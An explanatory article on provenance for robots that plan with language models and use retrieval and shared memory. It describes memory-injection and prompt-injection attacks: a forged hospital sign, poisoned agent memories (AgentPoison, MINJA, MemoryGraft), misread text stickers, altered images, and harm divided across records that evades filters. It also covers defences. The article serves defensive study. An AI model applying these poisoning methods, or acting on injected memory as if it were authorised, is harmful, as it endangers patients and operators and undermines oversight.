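# Provenance tracking for instructions and sensor data in robots with retrieval and persistent memory

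## How robots retrieve and remember, and what provenance means

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from, who or what produced it, and how it has changed since. It has become a concern in robotics because some robots now plan with a large language model, a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. These robots act on whatever their software gives the model as input. This includes the order a person has just given, but it may also include a page from a manual, the words on a sign, or a note the robot stored last week. A false statement in any of these can affect how a heavy machine moves.

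Two mechanisms supply the older material. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) looks up stored text, images or records and places them in the model's input before it answers or plans. Persistent memory is information a robot stores in one task or session and can retrieve in a later one. It is still the less common design in research. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 memory systems, 9 of which keep their contents from one episode to the next.

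### From a request to a movement

In the systems that Qin and colleagues survey, the language model usually picks an executor for the next step (a learned control policy, a motion planner, sometimes a person) instead of driving the robot directly. The robot's abilities are presented to the model as named functions with arguments. The model writes a call such as "go to (14.2, 3.0)" as text, ordinary software parses and runs it, and the result is returned to the model as input. *Industrial ReMEmbR* (Yammine, Wahidi and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "agent" for this arrangement, in which a language model runs in a loop. At each step, the model reads the task and its own history so far, then either calls a tool or gives a final answer. A cap on the number of steps ensures that the loop ends.

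General-purpose models can also control a robot arm directly. Qin and colleagues cite an average success rate of 22.48% for GPT-6 Astra over 42 simulated tasks, higher than the trained robot policies in the same comparison. They also note the delay and cost of running such a model.

A robot asked to fetch a blanket for room 12 might search its memory for blankets, drive to the linen cupboard, grasp a blanket, check that the grasp held, and drive to room 12. The later steps depend on the coordinates that the search returns.

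The search itself is simple. Software splits a collection into chunks and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers arranged so that items with similar meaning lie close together. When a question arrives, the software embeds that too and ranks the chunks by closeness, commonly by the cosine of the angle between the question's vector $q$ and the chunk's vector $d$:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

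The retriever then copies the few highest-scoring chunks into the model's input. The score depends only on $q$ and $d$, not on who wrote the chunk, so a forged maintenance notice ranks exactly as high as a genuine one with the same wording.

### ReMEmbR, step by step

A robot's experience comes as images, positions and times rather than documents, and most of it is repetitive. *ReMEmbR* (Anwar, Welsh and colleagues, 2024) handles this by turning video into sentences, and it serves as a baseline for several later systems.

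While the robot drives, its software cuts the camera stream into three-second segments and passes six frames from each to a captioning model. A second model turns the caption into an embedding. The system stores the embedding, the robot's position and the time as a memory entry in a vector database, which is built for nearest-neighbour search. The caption is written before anyone asks a question, so it has to serve whatever question comes later.

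When a user does ask something, a language-model agent searches the database through three functions, one taking a phrase, one a set of coordinates and one a clock time. It reads the entries that come back and either answers or searches again, for up to three rounds. In the notation of Anwar and colleagues, the agent should find the answer $A$ to a question $Q$ from the whole history $H$, but it works from a small retrieved subset $R$ and relies on the approximation

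$$p(A\mid H,Q)\approx p(A\mid R,Q), \qquad R\subseteq H.$$

The answer has separate fields for text, position, time and duration. If the position field holds coordinates, the navigation software can use them as its goal.

The group tested the system on 210 questions they wrote about seven recordings of a robot on a university campus. A place counted as correct if it was within 15 metres, and a time if it was within two minutes. With GPT-4o as the agent, the system scored 0.61 on the longest segments, and 0.50 when it was limited to one round of searching. These results are for 2024 models, but even with better models, the approximation still uses whatever is in $R$ in place of everything the robot has seen.

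The group also drove a wheeled robot around a large office for 25 minutes and then gave it spoken requests, which a speech recognition model turned into text. When asked for chips, the robot led the user to the right cafeteria shelf. But when asked for the soda machine, it went to a water fountain, because the captioner had described the fountain as a "silver machine" and the agent had only that description to work from.

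Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RAVEN*, call this loss the captioning bottleneck. Their system avoids it by storing an embedding of the image itself along with the frame, position and time, so the agent looks at retrieved images rather than captions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, their main configuration correctly answered 92% of the queries about real-robot recordings, compared with 77% for the caption-based design. There were only 21 of these queries, but the gap was wider on 157 simulated ones, at 80% to 55%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory is mostly a static database of past observations and can't yet handle constantly moving objects well.

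Xie, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied-RAG*, went the other way and added more text. Their system captions each image, then groups the captions by a score that weighs nearness in space against likeness in meaning,

$$S_{ij}=(1-\alpha)\,S_{ij}^{\text{spatial}}+\alpha\,S_{ij}^{\text{semantic}},$$

and has a language model write a summary of each group. The summaries become entries in their own right, and the process repeats upwards until it yields a set of trees that the authors call a semantic forest. To find a quiet place to read, a language model starts at the top, picks promising branches by their summaries, and works down. The entries it reaches go into the input of one more model call beside the user's request, and out comes a waypoint. Every level above the bottom is machine-written text about other machine-written text, and it decides where the search looks.

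### Memory for a fleet

*Industrial ReMEmbR* extends the 2024 design from one robot to many robots in a warehouse. Its motivating example is an aisle half blocked by clutter. Each robot loses some time steering around the clutter on its own, and an operator who looks into the delays days later has no record of the scene. With a shared memory, the other robots could use what the first one observed.

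Captioning every clip from every robot takes too many resources, so Yammine and colleagues skip the captions. Each robot encodes a three-second clip once, into three forms: a 768-number vector for searching, 60 vision tokens for describing the scene, and a compressed version of the video from which an operator can reconstruct the view. The image-processing half of a vision-language model normally passes vision tokens directly to the language half. In this system, the robot runs the image-processing half, and the server stores the tokens until somebody wants a description. The original camera frames stay on the robot.

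The agent keeps its three search functions and gains a fourth, which lets it ask the language half of the model about any entry it has retrieved. In all 450 tests, the stored tokens produced the same text as the unsplit model. For 100 robots, the group estimates that captioning everything would need about 36 graphics processors, while describing one clip in ten on request would need about one processor. This estimate somewhat overstates the new design's advantage because it assumes the old captioner processes one clip at a time.

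In ReMEmbR, the sentence that the agent reads is written when the memory is stored. In the fleet version, a model generates the sentence from stored tokens when someone asks a question, and a different question produces a different sentence from the same tokens. A record of that sentence's origin would therefore have to name the tokens, the decoding model and the question. Yammine and colleagues describe an entry that holds the search vector, the position and heading, the capture time, a traffic verdict and a pointer to the larger files. They list no identifier for the robot that wrote the entry, although the place and time would often be enough to identify it.

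The traffic verdict is the only thing the server puts into words in advance. It compares each new search vector with the averaged vectors of phrases describing a blocked aisle and a clear one, then stores a stock sentence for the closer match. Over 914 frames from a simulated warehouse, the verdict was right 71.3% of the time, averaged over blocked and clear aisles. When asked about traffic at the same spot, the agent gave the stored verdict in 913 of the 914 cases, although it had other searches available. The stored verdict was wrong in more than 250 of those frames.

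### What meets in the planner's input

By the time a planner of this kind chooses an action, its input may hold material of six kinds.

| Information | How it gets into the input | Who can shape it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator commands | A typed or spoken order, or a task from fleet software | People and programs entitled to give orders |
| Overheard speech | Speech recognition turns nearby sound into text | Anybody within range of the microphone |
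| Sensor readings | Software writes out position, time, distances or battery level | The robot's hardware, and anything that can disturb it |
| Text read from the scene | A vision model reads a sign, label or screen | Whoever made or placed the sign |
| Retrieved documents | A search copies passages from manuals, policies or map notes | The authors and editors of those documents |
| The robot's own summaries | A language model condenses old entries and a later search returns the result | The summarising model, and everybody in the rows above |

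Discarding the rows that contain scene text, the most obvious candidates among the risky rows, would make a robot safer but much less useful. One of the example questions that Anwar and colleagues give is where the closest bathroom is, and they expect the robot to use the bathroom signs it has passed. The test set for RAVEN has a category of questions about small numbers and text.

All six kinds arrive together because a language model takes a single sequence of tokens as input and predicts what follows. The software that calls the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's order, the retrieved entries and the tool results into that sequence. Images can be included too. For example, Industrial ReMEmbR inserts its stored vision tokens into a slot in the middle of an ordinary text prompt.

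Database software had a similar problem and solved it. In SQL, the usual language for querying databases, a parameterised query fixes which part is the command and which part is data, and the database engine never runs the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because they don't handle instructions and data separately and only predict the next token. A model can therefore treat text in the material it reads as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Developers can mark untrusted passages or train a model to give them less weight. David C accepts that such measures make an attack harder, but thinks it quite possible that none will ever prevent these attacks completely. Yammine and colleagues expect prompt injection in warehouses,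 through a sign or screen in view of a camera, and are still developing their protective layer against it.

### Provenance and its neighbours

If the model cannot reliably distinguish between its inputs, the software around it can at least record where each one came from. For a camera observation, this provenance record might include the robot, the camera, the time and the model that wrote the caption.

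Provenance is distinct from accuracy. Anyone could have traced the "silver machine" entry to a known robot, a known place and a small captioning model, but the robot still drove to the wrong object. An anonymous note can also be true.

A confidence score is a program's estimate of how likely a record is to be correct. *BetaMem* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps confidence separate from origin in a robot's memory. Each entry has one field for confidence, another for the identifiers of the source observations, and a third for status, which separates what the robot observed from what it inferred. This separation is sensible because a sharp, well-lit photograph of a forged sign will yield a very confident reading of the letters, but that confidence doesn't extend to who put the sign up.

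Access control determines who may read from a store or write to it. It applies at the moment of access and need not leave any record on the entry. It also misses the most important case for a robot with a camera, in which someone writes a sign and the robot stores the text. The sign's author needs no permission because the robot, which has permission, writes the entry to its own memory.

A citation links an answer to the material behind it. The live traffic map in Industrial ReMEmbR does something similar by showing, beside each robot, where the memory behind the current answer was recorded. This lets an operator trace the answer only as far as the memory entry, whereas provenance also links the entry to whatever produced it. When a language model writes the citation, the citation is also generated text and may point to the wrong place.

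### A sign beside the lift

In this invented case, a hospital's small fleet of delivery robots shares a memory. On Monday afternoon, Robot 1 passes a printed sheet taped beside the main lift. The sheet reads, "Lift broken. Staff have approved use of the loading-dock door." That door opens onto the yard, and robots do not normally use it. The robot's vision model reads the sheet, and the robot stores an entry with the place and time: "Sign by main lift: lift broken, staff have approved use of loading-dock door."

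Overnight, a language model condenses the day's entries into a summary. One line reads, "Main lift out of service. Staff have approved the loading-dock door for deliveries." The summary omits the word "sign," which was in the original entry. The other robots receive it in the morning.

Each step has a counterpart in a real system. *Learning to Live* (AgiBot Yuanzheng Research Team, 2026) describes a robot that watches continuously, saves selected images and records, links them in a later consolidation step, and can use a remembered observation as a destination. *MEMORA* (2026) also consolidates long stretches of experience offline into a memory that can ground a robot's plans. *A Semantic Autonomy Framework for VLM-Integrated Indoor Mobile Robots* (2026) passes memory between robots by compiling a digest on one and installing it on another. A remembered line can also lead to robot movement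 in household assistants such as the one in *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (Astribot Team, 2026), which puts authorisation checks between the memory and the movement.

The sheet contains two claims. A robot can test whether the lift works by calling it, but no camera can show whether people gave their approval. The sheet may have been taped up in good faith by a porter after a call to the facilities office, or by somebody who wants medicines to leave by an outside door, and it would look the same in both cases.

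On Tuesday a pharmacist asks Robot 4, which has not been near the lift, to take a box of medicines to the third floor. The robot searches memory for the route and retrieves the line from the summary. The line enters the planner's input as a plain statement that staff have approved the door, in the same sequence of tokens as the pharmacist's request.

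## Injected memory and the argument for tracking sources

If somebody taped up the sheet beside the lift to mislead the robots, that was memory injection. The term, for which many authors use "memory poisoning", covers any way of getting a false or hostile entry into a store that a robot later retrieves from. The attacker did not need access to the database, because Robot 1 stored the text itself.

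Other kinds of attack could also send the medicines out through the yard. In a one-off prompt injection, hostile text works only while it is in the model's input, so a sign carrying such text might turn Robot 1 around on Monday and have no effect on Tuesday. Sensor spoofing gives a sensor a false signal, such as counterfeit satellite positioning, and the readings recover when the signal stops. A backdoor is stored in the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. An attacker tampers with the training so that a chosen trigger later causes harmful behaviour, and wiping the robot's memory does not remove the backdoor.

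*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, classifies these threats by the part of the robot they affect. It lists sensor attacks under perception, backdoors under perception, planning and action, and memory poisoning and tool misuse under what it calls the agentic system. But one attack can lead to another. A prompt injection may cause the robot to write the poisoned memory, and a spoofed sensor reading becomes a false memory once the robot stores it.

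### What persistence adds

An attacker who relies on prompt injection has to get the text into the model's input every time. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the system has memory, one successful write is enough, and the attacker needs no further access.

A malicious memory entry can also cause harm weeks after it is written. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a detector that examines one exchange at a time never covers both the write and the harm. In the hospital, neither Monday's sheet nor Tuesday's request looks suspicious on its own.

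Lin and colleagues add two differences. First, the whole store now needs protection, because a cluster of slightly biased entries can shift an agent's behaviour even when no single entry is biased enough for a filter to flag. Second, a shared store carries an entry to agents and users that had no contact with its source, as the overnight summary carried one to Robot 4.

### Results from software agents

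The early demonstrations gave the attacker a good deal of help. AgentPoison, which Zhaorun Chen and colleagues published in 2024, assumed that the attacker could write directly to the agent's store. Its targets included a driving agent, attacked in software. Lin and colleagues report its success rate as at least 80% with fewer than 0.1% of the entries poisoned. But the attack also needs a trigger phrase in the later request. In *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026), every test request that included the phrase retrieved a poisoned entry, compared with a quarter of those without it. To attack the hospital this way, someone would have to get the phrase into the pharmacist's own order.

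MINJA, by Dong and colleagues (2025), does not need direct access to the memory. The attacker is an ordinary user whose questions lead the agent to write the harmful record itself. Gowda quotes an injection success rate of 98.2%, which counts the records written, whether or not they later cause harm. The attack also needs a favourable setting, in which one user's conversations are saved to a store that the agent searches when handling other users' requests. A robot with a single owner would not have such a store, but a hospital fleet might. Dash and colleagues exclude both attackers who can act as users and stores shared between users, because they consider these stronger assumptions than the outside attacker they study.

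Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, attacked an agent's record of its own successes. The agent, which analyzes data using GPT-4o, looks up similar past tasks and imitates what worked. They used a document containing code, which the agent ran, to give it a store of 110 past tasks, 10 of which recommended unsafe shortcuts. The agent retrieved 48 records over 12 ordinary requests, and 23 of them (48%) came from the 10 poisoned records, which made up only 9% of the store. Srivastava and He wrote the 12 requests themselves. They also counted retrievals, so the 48% measures how often bad advice reached the model, not how often the model followed it.

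Dash and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They begin by distinguishing four channels through which an agent writes to long-term memory. The hospital examples in the last column are invented.

| Write channel | What starts the write | What settles the content | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that asks the agent to store something | The text itself | A notice asks robots to remember a new route |
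| Standing policy | Content that seems to fit the developer's rule about what to keep | The model's judgement | A robot keeps the lift notice because route changes count as useful |
| Compaction | A full input or the end of a session | The summarising prompt and the model | The overnight summary |
| Experience into procedure | A task that the agent has completed or repaired | The model's view of what is reusable | One delivery through the yard becomes the standard method |

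ReMEmbR doesn't exactly fit any of these. It captions everything it films, without a model selecting what is worth remembering, so an attacker's sign only has to be in view and appear in the caption.

The group then names nine vulnerabilities that make the channels exploitable. Two are in the model, which has no firm boundary between instructions and data and loses track of who supplied what once sources mix. Two are in the prompts, which give vague rules about what to keep and ask for summaries without regard to where content came from. The other five are in the surrounding software. It doesn't check memory writes before they happen, all sources share one input, and outsiders can influence when compaction occurs by supplying long material. The agent also saves new procedures without inspection, and if it revises its own procedures, it may build on a poisoned one.

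To measure the effect, Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 cases on two software assistants, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. In each case, they placed hostile content in something the agent had to process, such as a file or an email. After the session, they used a second language model to check whether the content had reached long-term memory. They then asked a related question in a new session to see whether the entry affected the response.

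The content reached memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on HERMES. When it did, it affected the later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging the results gives roughly 5% for both steps together on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. The gap exists largely because HERMES keeps more and places its stored memory in the model's input at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw's model has to call a search function to retrieve memories.

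Even the lower rate could matter over time. If an entry had a 17.4% chance of taking effect on each related task, independently of the others, the chance of at least one effect in ten tasks would be

$$1-(1-0.174)^{10}\approx 0.85.$$

The true figure is probably lower, because the 17.4% averages over entries that work often and entries that never work.

A label that the model merely reads does not look like strong protection. In the email, chat and web cases, Dash and colleagues put the hostile text in a marked block and told the agent to treat it as untrusted external data, and the averages include those cases.

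### A misread label in a simulated home

Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, study a system closer to a working robot, though also entirely in simulation. Their household robot has to find a named object, pick it up and carry it to a given place. It keeps a three-dimensional map of the home, divided into cells five centimetres wide, and labels each occupied cell with what is there. The attacker leaves a sticker printed with the target object's name somewhere along the robot's route.

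The label gets into the map in three steps. A detector finds the objects in a camera image and crops each one. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, then compares each crop with the name of the wanted object. If the best score is above 0.28, the software writes that name into the map at that object's position. Since CLIP responds to printed words as well as shapes, a piece of paper with "cup" on it can score like a cup.

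Iranmanesh and Liu started from 1,199 test episodes, most of which the robot failed even without an attack. They kept the 10 it completed and the 49 in which it failed only at putting the object down, so that they could attribute any new error to the sticker. With the sticker in place, the robot picked the wrong thing in 40 of the 59 episodes, an attack success rate of 67.8%. In 37 of the 40 it picked up the sticker. In the other three it took a knife standing in front of the sticker.

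In several episodes the robot saw the sticker early, kept exploring for some seconds, and then used the map to return and pick it up. The software never checked the stored label against a new image before the grasp, so a single misreading determined the rest of the episode. In the 19 episodes where the attack failed, the sticker never scored above the threshold, because of the viewing angle or because something blocked the view.

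The standard version of this robot uses only the detector, which doesn't read text. Iranmanesh and Liu added the CLIP step to represent other designs that do, after first confirming the misreading on EmbCLIP, a navigation agent built by another group. They placed the sticker where the robot would meet it before the real object. The simulator attaches an object to the gripper without modelling the grasp. The most important limit for memory is that the map lasts for one episode, so the experiment shows that a stored error can outlast the observation that caused it, but not that it can carry over from one day's work to the next.

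Iranmanesh and Liu include the lack of provenance tracking for labels among the gaps that leave the system exploitable. They propose three changes but tested none of them. The robot could require the same label from several viewpoints before writing it to the map. That might have prevented the errors in the knife episodes, where the sticker was in the background of a picture, but a sticker can be legible from many angles. The robot could also run CLIP again just before grasping, but the sticker was still in view at that point, so CLIP would probably make the same mistake. The most promising proposal is to look for printed text in the cut-out and treat the resulting label as untrusted until something else confirms it. This is a simple form of provenance tracking because it marks which labels may have come from writing rather than from an object's shape. It would also flag many ordinary objects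 with printed text, such as cereal boxes.

There is less evidence from physical machines. Iranmanesh and Liu report that CHAI, an earlier attack using printed signs, succeeded in more than 87% of experiments with real robotic vehicles. Those experiments measured the vehicles' immediate decisions and did not involve stored memory.

### Altered pictures in long-term memory

RAVEN's results showed that a robot avoids some of the losses of captioning by storing images, but an attacker can manipulate those images. In *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026) changed pictures too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that each one resembled, to a model, a different picture chosen by the attacker. The attacker could not edit text and had no access to the memory system or the models behind it.

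The targets were conversational software agents, not robots, with five different memory systems. In one set of tests, the altered picture replaced one that the user had already described in words. The agent's later answers resembled the attacker's chosen picture 61.6% of the time, averaged over the five systems. In the other set, the picture came with a new topic and no description, and the agent repeated the attacker's false claim 58.4% of the time. Individual systems ranged from 37% to 82%.

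For comparison, Bouzidi and colleagues also stored the attacker's chosen picture without disguise. This succeeded in 67.9% of the tests with a description, so the disguise lowered the attack's success rate only a little. The damage to ordinary answers was smaller than these rates suggest, since the words stored beside a picture were often enough to answer the question. The tests with new topics seem to have used only about 16 questions per system, because the rate for each of the five systems is a multiple of one sixteenth.

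To do this to a robot, an attacker would need access to images between the camera and the store. Bouzidi and colleagues mention malicious software that intercepts images on their way from a camera to an agent. A sign on a wall would not have the same effect. A robot also sees most places in many frames, so one altered frame would probably matter less than one altered picture in a conversation.

Unlike the hospital sheet, which was already false when the camera saw it, this image was accurate when captured, and somebody changed it afterwards. A provenance record that named the right camera would be correct but misleading unless it also let someone check whether the image had been changed.

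### The argument for provenance

People who recommend provenance as a defence against injected memory are relying on five claims, usually without separating them.

1. Inspecting the content of entries cannot reliably find the injected ones.
2. A system can record where an entry came from when it writes the entry, and can protect that record.
3. The record can survive summarising.
4. Rules based on origin can block harmful actions and leave the robot useful.
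5. A trusted origin is good enough evidence to act on.

If the claim about inspection is false, a simpler content filter would be enough. If summarising removes the record of a memory's source, the hospital loses that record on the first night, when the summary drops the word "sign". Rules that block every entry derived from a sign would stop the bad delivery, but they would also stop the robot from using signs to find a bathroom. If a trusted origin is poor evidence that an instruction is right, the robot may follow a mistaken nurse as readily as it followed the sheet.

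Lin and colleagues make the fullest case for tracking sources. Most of them work at MemTensor, which develops memory for AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They want every entry to have an authenticated source with permission to write it, so that outside material can't enter memory as though the user had endorsed it. They also want each entry to be traceable through any summaries to the original write, so that people investigating a breach can identify which source was responsible and which later entries depend on it. They accept that permission to write doesn't establish that the content is true or that the robot may act on it.

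Dash and colleagues recommend recording each entry's source for a more practical reason. A false network policy can read exactly like a real one, but if each entry includes its source, the retriever can rank doubtful entries lower or exclude them.

Srivastava and He propose that the agent digitally sign each record of a task it has completed and validated, and that the retriever discard unsigned records. A digital signature is a value made with a secret key that lets others check who signed the data and that it hasn't changed. Srivastava and He did not test the scheme, but it would probably exclude the records that their attack placed in the store, since the attacker doesn't have the key. If the hospital extended the scheme to observations, it would do less against the sheet beside the lift, because Robot 1 wrote that entry and would correctly sign it with its own key.

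Later sections test the claims about recording, summarising, rules and trust. The claim about inspection can be tested against the attacks above.

### Can inspection find the injected entries?

Filters designed for prompt injection miss a large share of memory attacks. Dash and colleagues tested four of these filters on their hostile inputs. PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as a guard, had the best balance between detection and false alarms, catching 68% of attacks and wrongly flagging 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of attacks with an explicit signal, such as a command to remember something, but only 43% of those written as plain facts, past experiences or procedures. The sheet beside the lift is of the second kind, since it contains only plain statements. Retraining another filter, PIGuard, on memory attacks closed the gap between the two kinds, but the retrained filter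 caught slightly under half of each.

Bouzidi and colleagues had a language model check the descriptions of altered pictures before the agent stored them, and the attack succeeded exactly as often as without the check. The descriptions were fluent and plausible, and the checking model had no other view of the scene to compare them with. Blurring the pictures worked better, reducing the average success rate from 35.9% to 15.6% in this set of tests. But blurring doesn't identify which pictures were altered, and it damages fine detail along with the alteration, which could be a problem for a robot that has to read room numbers.

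The household robot can't use its score to exclude the sticker either. In the episodes that Iranmanesh and Liu examined, unwanted objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25 and the wanted object between 0.28 and 0.30. The sticker scored in the same range as the wanted object, so a threshold high enough to exclude the sticker would also exclude the object.

Gowda's results point the other way. An injected entry is useful to an attacker only if later requests retrieve it, so it has to lie close to those requests in the embedding space. MEMSAD measures that closeness before storing anything. For a candidate entry $c$ and a history $\mathcal{H}$ of recent requests, the basic score is

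$$s(c;\mathcal{H})=\max_{q\in\mathcal{H}}\cos\big(E(c),E(q)\big),$$

where $E$ is the embedding. The software rejects an entry whose score is more than a set number of standard deviations above the average for known harmless entries. Under this score, an attacker who gradually moves an entry away from past requests to avoid detection also makes it less likely to be retrieved. Combinations of detectors caught every instance of the three attacks that Gowda tested, including versions of AgentPoison and MINJA, with no false alarms.

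That is a strong result against those attacks, and it shows that inspection can be useful. But the argument assumes smooth movement through the embedding space, while words change in jumps. Gowda found that replacing words with synonyms avoided detection with almost no loss of retrieval. A more basic limit is that this score, like the retrieval score it is built on, is the same for a genuine notice and a forged one with the same wording. Lin and colleagues cite further work in which plain false statements passed content screening.

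All of these checks judge entries one at a time. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when no single entry is harmful. They tested ten language models in software agents on a benchmark of 1,227 hand-checked cases. Some cases use a single openly harmful record. Others divide the harm among several records, each plausible alone, or use a record that has no effect until a particular situation arises.

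In a hospital, an attacker might divide false directions among three notes in a robot's memory. One note records that the pharmacy has two collection points, another that the second one has shorter queues, and another that the second one is in the yard. Each looks like an ordinary remark about the building when checked alone, but a robot that retrieves all three together has directions to the wrong place.

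With no defence, the poisoned memory produced the attacker's intended behaviour in 55% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-5, one of the newest models tested, had the highest rate, so there is little sign that better models were safer. Checking each record for consistency before storing it greatly reduced the attacks that used one openly harmful record, but did not reliably stop the divided or dormant ones.

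To find out why, Gao and colleagues removed retrieved records and ran the model again. If $r$ is the response with every record present and $r_{-i}$ the response without record $i$, the influence of that record is $\Delta_i=d(r,r_{-i})$, where $d$ measures how much the response changed. For a pair of records they compute

$$\Omega_{ij}=\Delta_i+\Delta_j-d(r,r_{-ij}),$$

where $r_{-ij}$ is the response without either. Suppose that the robot goes to the yard only if it has both the note about queues and the note about location, and count a changed destination as 1. Removing either note changes the destination, so each has an influence of 1. Removing both also changes it once, which gives $\Omega=1+1-1=1$. Two records with separate effects that simply add up would give 0. The harm in the divided cases lies in this interaction, which does not exist when the first note arrives and the others are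 still unwritten.

A defender could inspect the retrieved records together, just before the robot acts. Gao and colleagues' results on write-time checks don't rule that out, and it is the best remaining argument for inspection. Using the removal test for this would take a lot of computation. Ten retrieved records would need ten single removals and 45 paired ones, or 55 extra runs of the model. The test also can't show whether a record changed the response for the worse, so a genuine move of the pharmacy's collection point would produce the same pattern as an attack.

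The claim about inspection therefore holds for checks on each entry as the robot writes it, but is less certain for checks on everything the robot has retrieved. Software that tracks origin does not need to recognise the harmful combination. If all three notes came from paper on a wall, the software can establish that the route did not come from an identified member of staff, provided the robot stored that source when it read the notes.

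## Source: what is recorded when an entry is written

Robot 1's entry about the lift showed its source only in the word "sign", which the overnight summary dropped. A provenance record keeps such information in separate fields, which ordinary software can read and copy without relying on a language model to repeat them.

The fields below come from several robot memory designs. The writer of an entry is a principal, meaning a person, device or program that can write entries under its own identity.

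| Field | What it holds | For the sheet beside the lift |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | The principal that put the entry in the store | Robot 1 |
| Author | Whoever produced the content | Unknown |
| Source type | How the information arrived: sensor, speech, text in the scene, document, earlier entry | Text in the scene |
| Capture device | The sensor that picked it up | Robot 1's front camera |
| Time | Moment of capture, moment of storage, and the period the claim covers | Monday 15:10, stored two seconds later, no end date |
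| Place and coordinate frame | A position, and the map that gives the numbers meaning | (31.5, 8.0) on version 12 of the ground-floor map |
| Transformation | What software did to the raw material | A vision model read the text |
| Pointer to raw evidence | An identifier for the original image or sound | The camera frame, kept on Robot 1 |
| Scope | The people, places or tasks that the information applies to | Unclear |
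| Verification status | Whether anything has checked the claim, and what | Nothing has |

The time field records three times because any one alone can be misleading. If Robot 1 lost its network connection on Monday and uploaded the entry on Wednesday, the storage time would make a two-day-old sheet look new. Liu and colleagues keep all three times in BetaMem so that a later correction doesn't erase the capture time. They also store the map version, since the same coordinates may point to a different corridor after the hospital remaps the floor.

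Ordinary software should fill in as many fields as it can. The camera's software already has the device's identity and the time, and a language model may get them wrong when copying them. Before training, the small model that generates BetaMem's entries complied with the store's rules only 50.9% of the time. Its errors included timestamps in the wrong format. Training raised compliance to 86.2% on 20 test clips, which leaves many faulty writes for other software to repair or reject.

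### The W3C model

A table of fields describes one entry, but a record of how the words got from the paper to the entry has to connect several things and events. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, designed a general vocabulary for this called PROV.

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three basic types. An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects, such as the sheet or the camera frame. If somebody crosses out a line on the sheet, the altered sheet is a new entity. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions. An agent can be a person, an organisation or running software, so the term covers more than a language model running in a loop.

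Seven core relations connect these types. Usage links an activity to an entity it uses, and generation links an entity to the activity that produced it. Communication links two activities when one uses something the other produced. Derivation links an entity to an earlier one that affected it. Attribution links an entity to a responsible agent, and association links an activity to a responsible agent. Delegation links an agent to another agent it acts for.

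In W3C's text notation, the sheet's history might look like this, with a dash wherever optional information is missing:

```
entity(sheet)
entity(frame)
entity(entry)
activity(write_sheet)
activity(photograph)
activity(read_text)
agent(robot1)
agent(vision_model, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])

wasGeneratedBy(sheet, write_sheet, -)
wasAssociatedWith(write_sheet, -, -, [prov:role="author"])

used(photograph, sheet, 2026-10-05T15:10:00)
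wasGeneratedBy(frame, photograph, 2026-10-05T15:10:00)
wasAssociatedWith(photograph, robot1, -)

used(read_text, frame, -)
wasGeneratedBy(entry, read_text, 2026-10-05T15:10:02)
wasAssociatedWith(read_text, vision_model, -)

wasDerivedFrom(entry, sheet, [prov:type='prov:Quotation'])
wasAttributedTo(entry, robot1)
```

The author line has a role but no agent, meaning that somebody wrote the sheet but the record doesn't identify them. The derivation is a quotation, W3C's term for repeating all or part of an entity. Whoever repeats it need not be the original author, so the graph can attribute the entry to Robot 1 without attributing the sheet to the robot.

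The graph has no delegation line, but the software could add one if the hospital established that a porter put up the sheet for the facilities office. W3C gives the example of a student who publishes a web page about a university department. The student's identity may not matter, but it may matter a great deal that the department told the student to publish it. Whoever wrote "staff have approved" was claiming a relation of this kind, and Robot 1 has no grounds for recording it as fact.

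Derivation is harder to record than usage. W3C points out that an artist may mix paint that never reaches the canvas, and the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, a planner may receive ten memory entries and base its route on two. Software can easily log all ten as used, but PROV does not specify how to decide which ones affected the result.

Even a correct derivation shows only influence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, separates what influences an agent's action from the evidence that supports it. It notes that a false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. The sheet may fully explain why Robot 4 drove to the yard without being evidence that anybody approved the door.

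The graph is also a set of claims made by Robot 1's software. PROV can record where these claims came from by using bundles, which are named sets of provenance statements that can have provenance of their own. Robot 4 could record that it received the sheet's history from Robot 1, although it would need a digital signature to check that nobody had altered the history in transit.

### What the robot saw and what somebody told it

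In *When "No Worries" Went Wrong*, Khalastchi (2026) draws lessons from a three-year project on robots that interact with people, and recommends storing people's statements as evidence, with a source, scope, timestamp, confidence and verification status attached. In the paper's example, Charlie told a robot ten minutes ago that a door was locked. The robot can store that he said so, but it can't conclude that the door is locked now.

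How much a statement can be trusted depends on its subject. A person's own account is a good source for their preferences. A claim about who holds a public office needs a current check, and a claim about the state of a door needs a recent sensor reading.

The status "verified" is too vague, as an episode from the project shows. Someone asked the robot who the US president was, and it answered from a language model's built-in knowledge and gave the date of that knowledge. When a user's statement conflicted with an answer, the software asked for confirmation before changing its permanent record. Khalastchi notes that the confirmation corrected the record but did not independently establish who was president. A useful status field would therefore show whether the same person repeated the claim or a separate source supported it.

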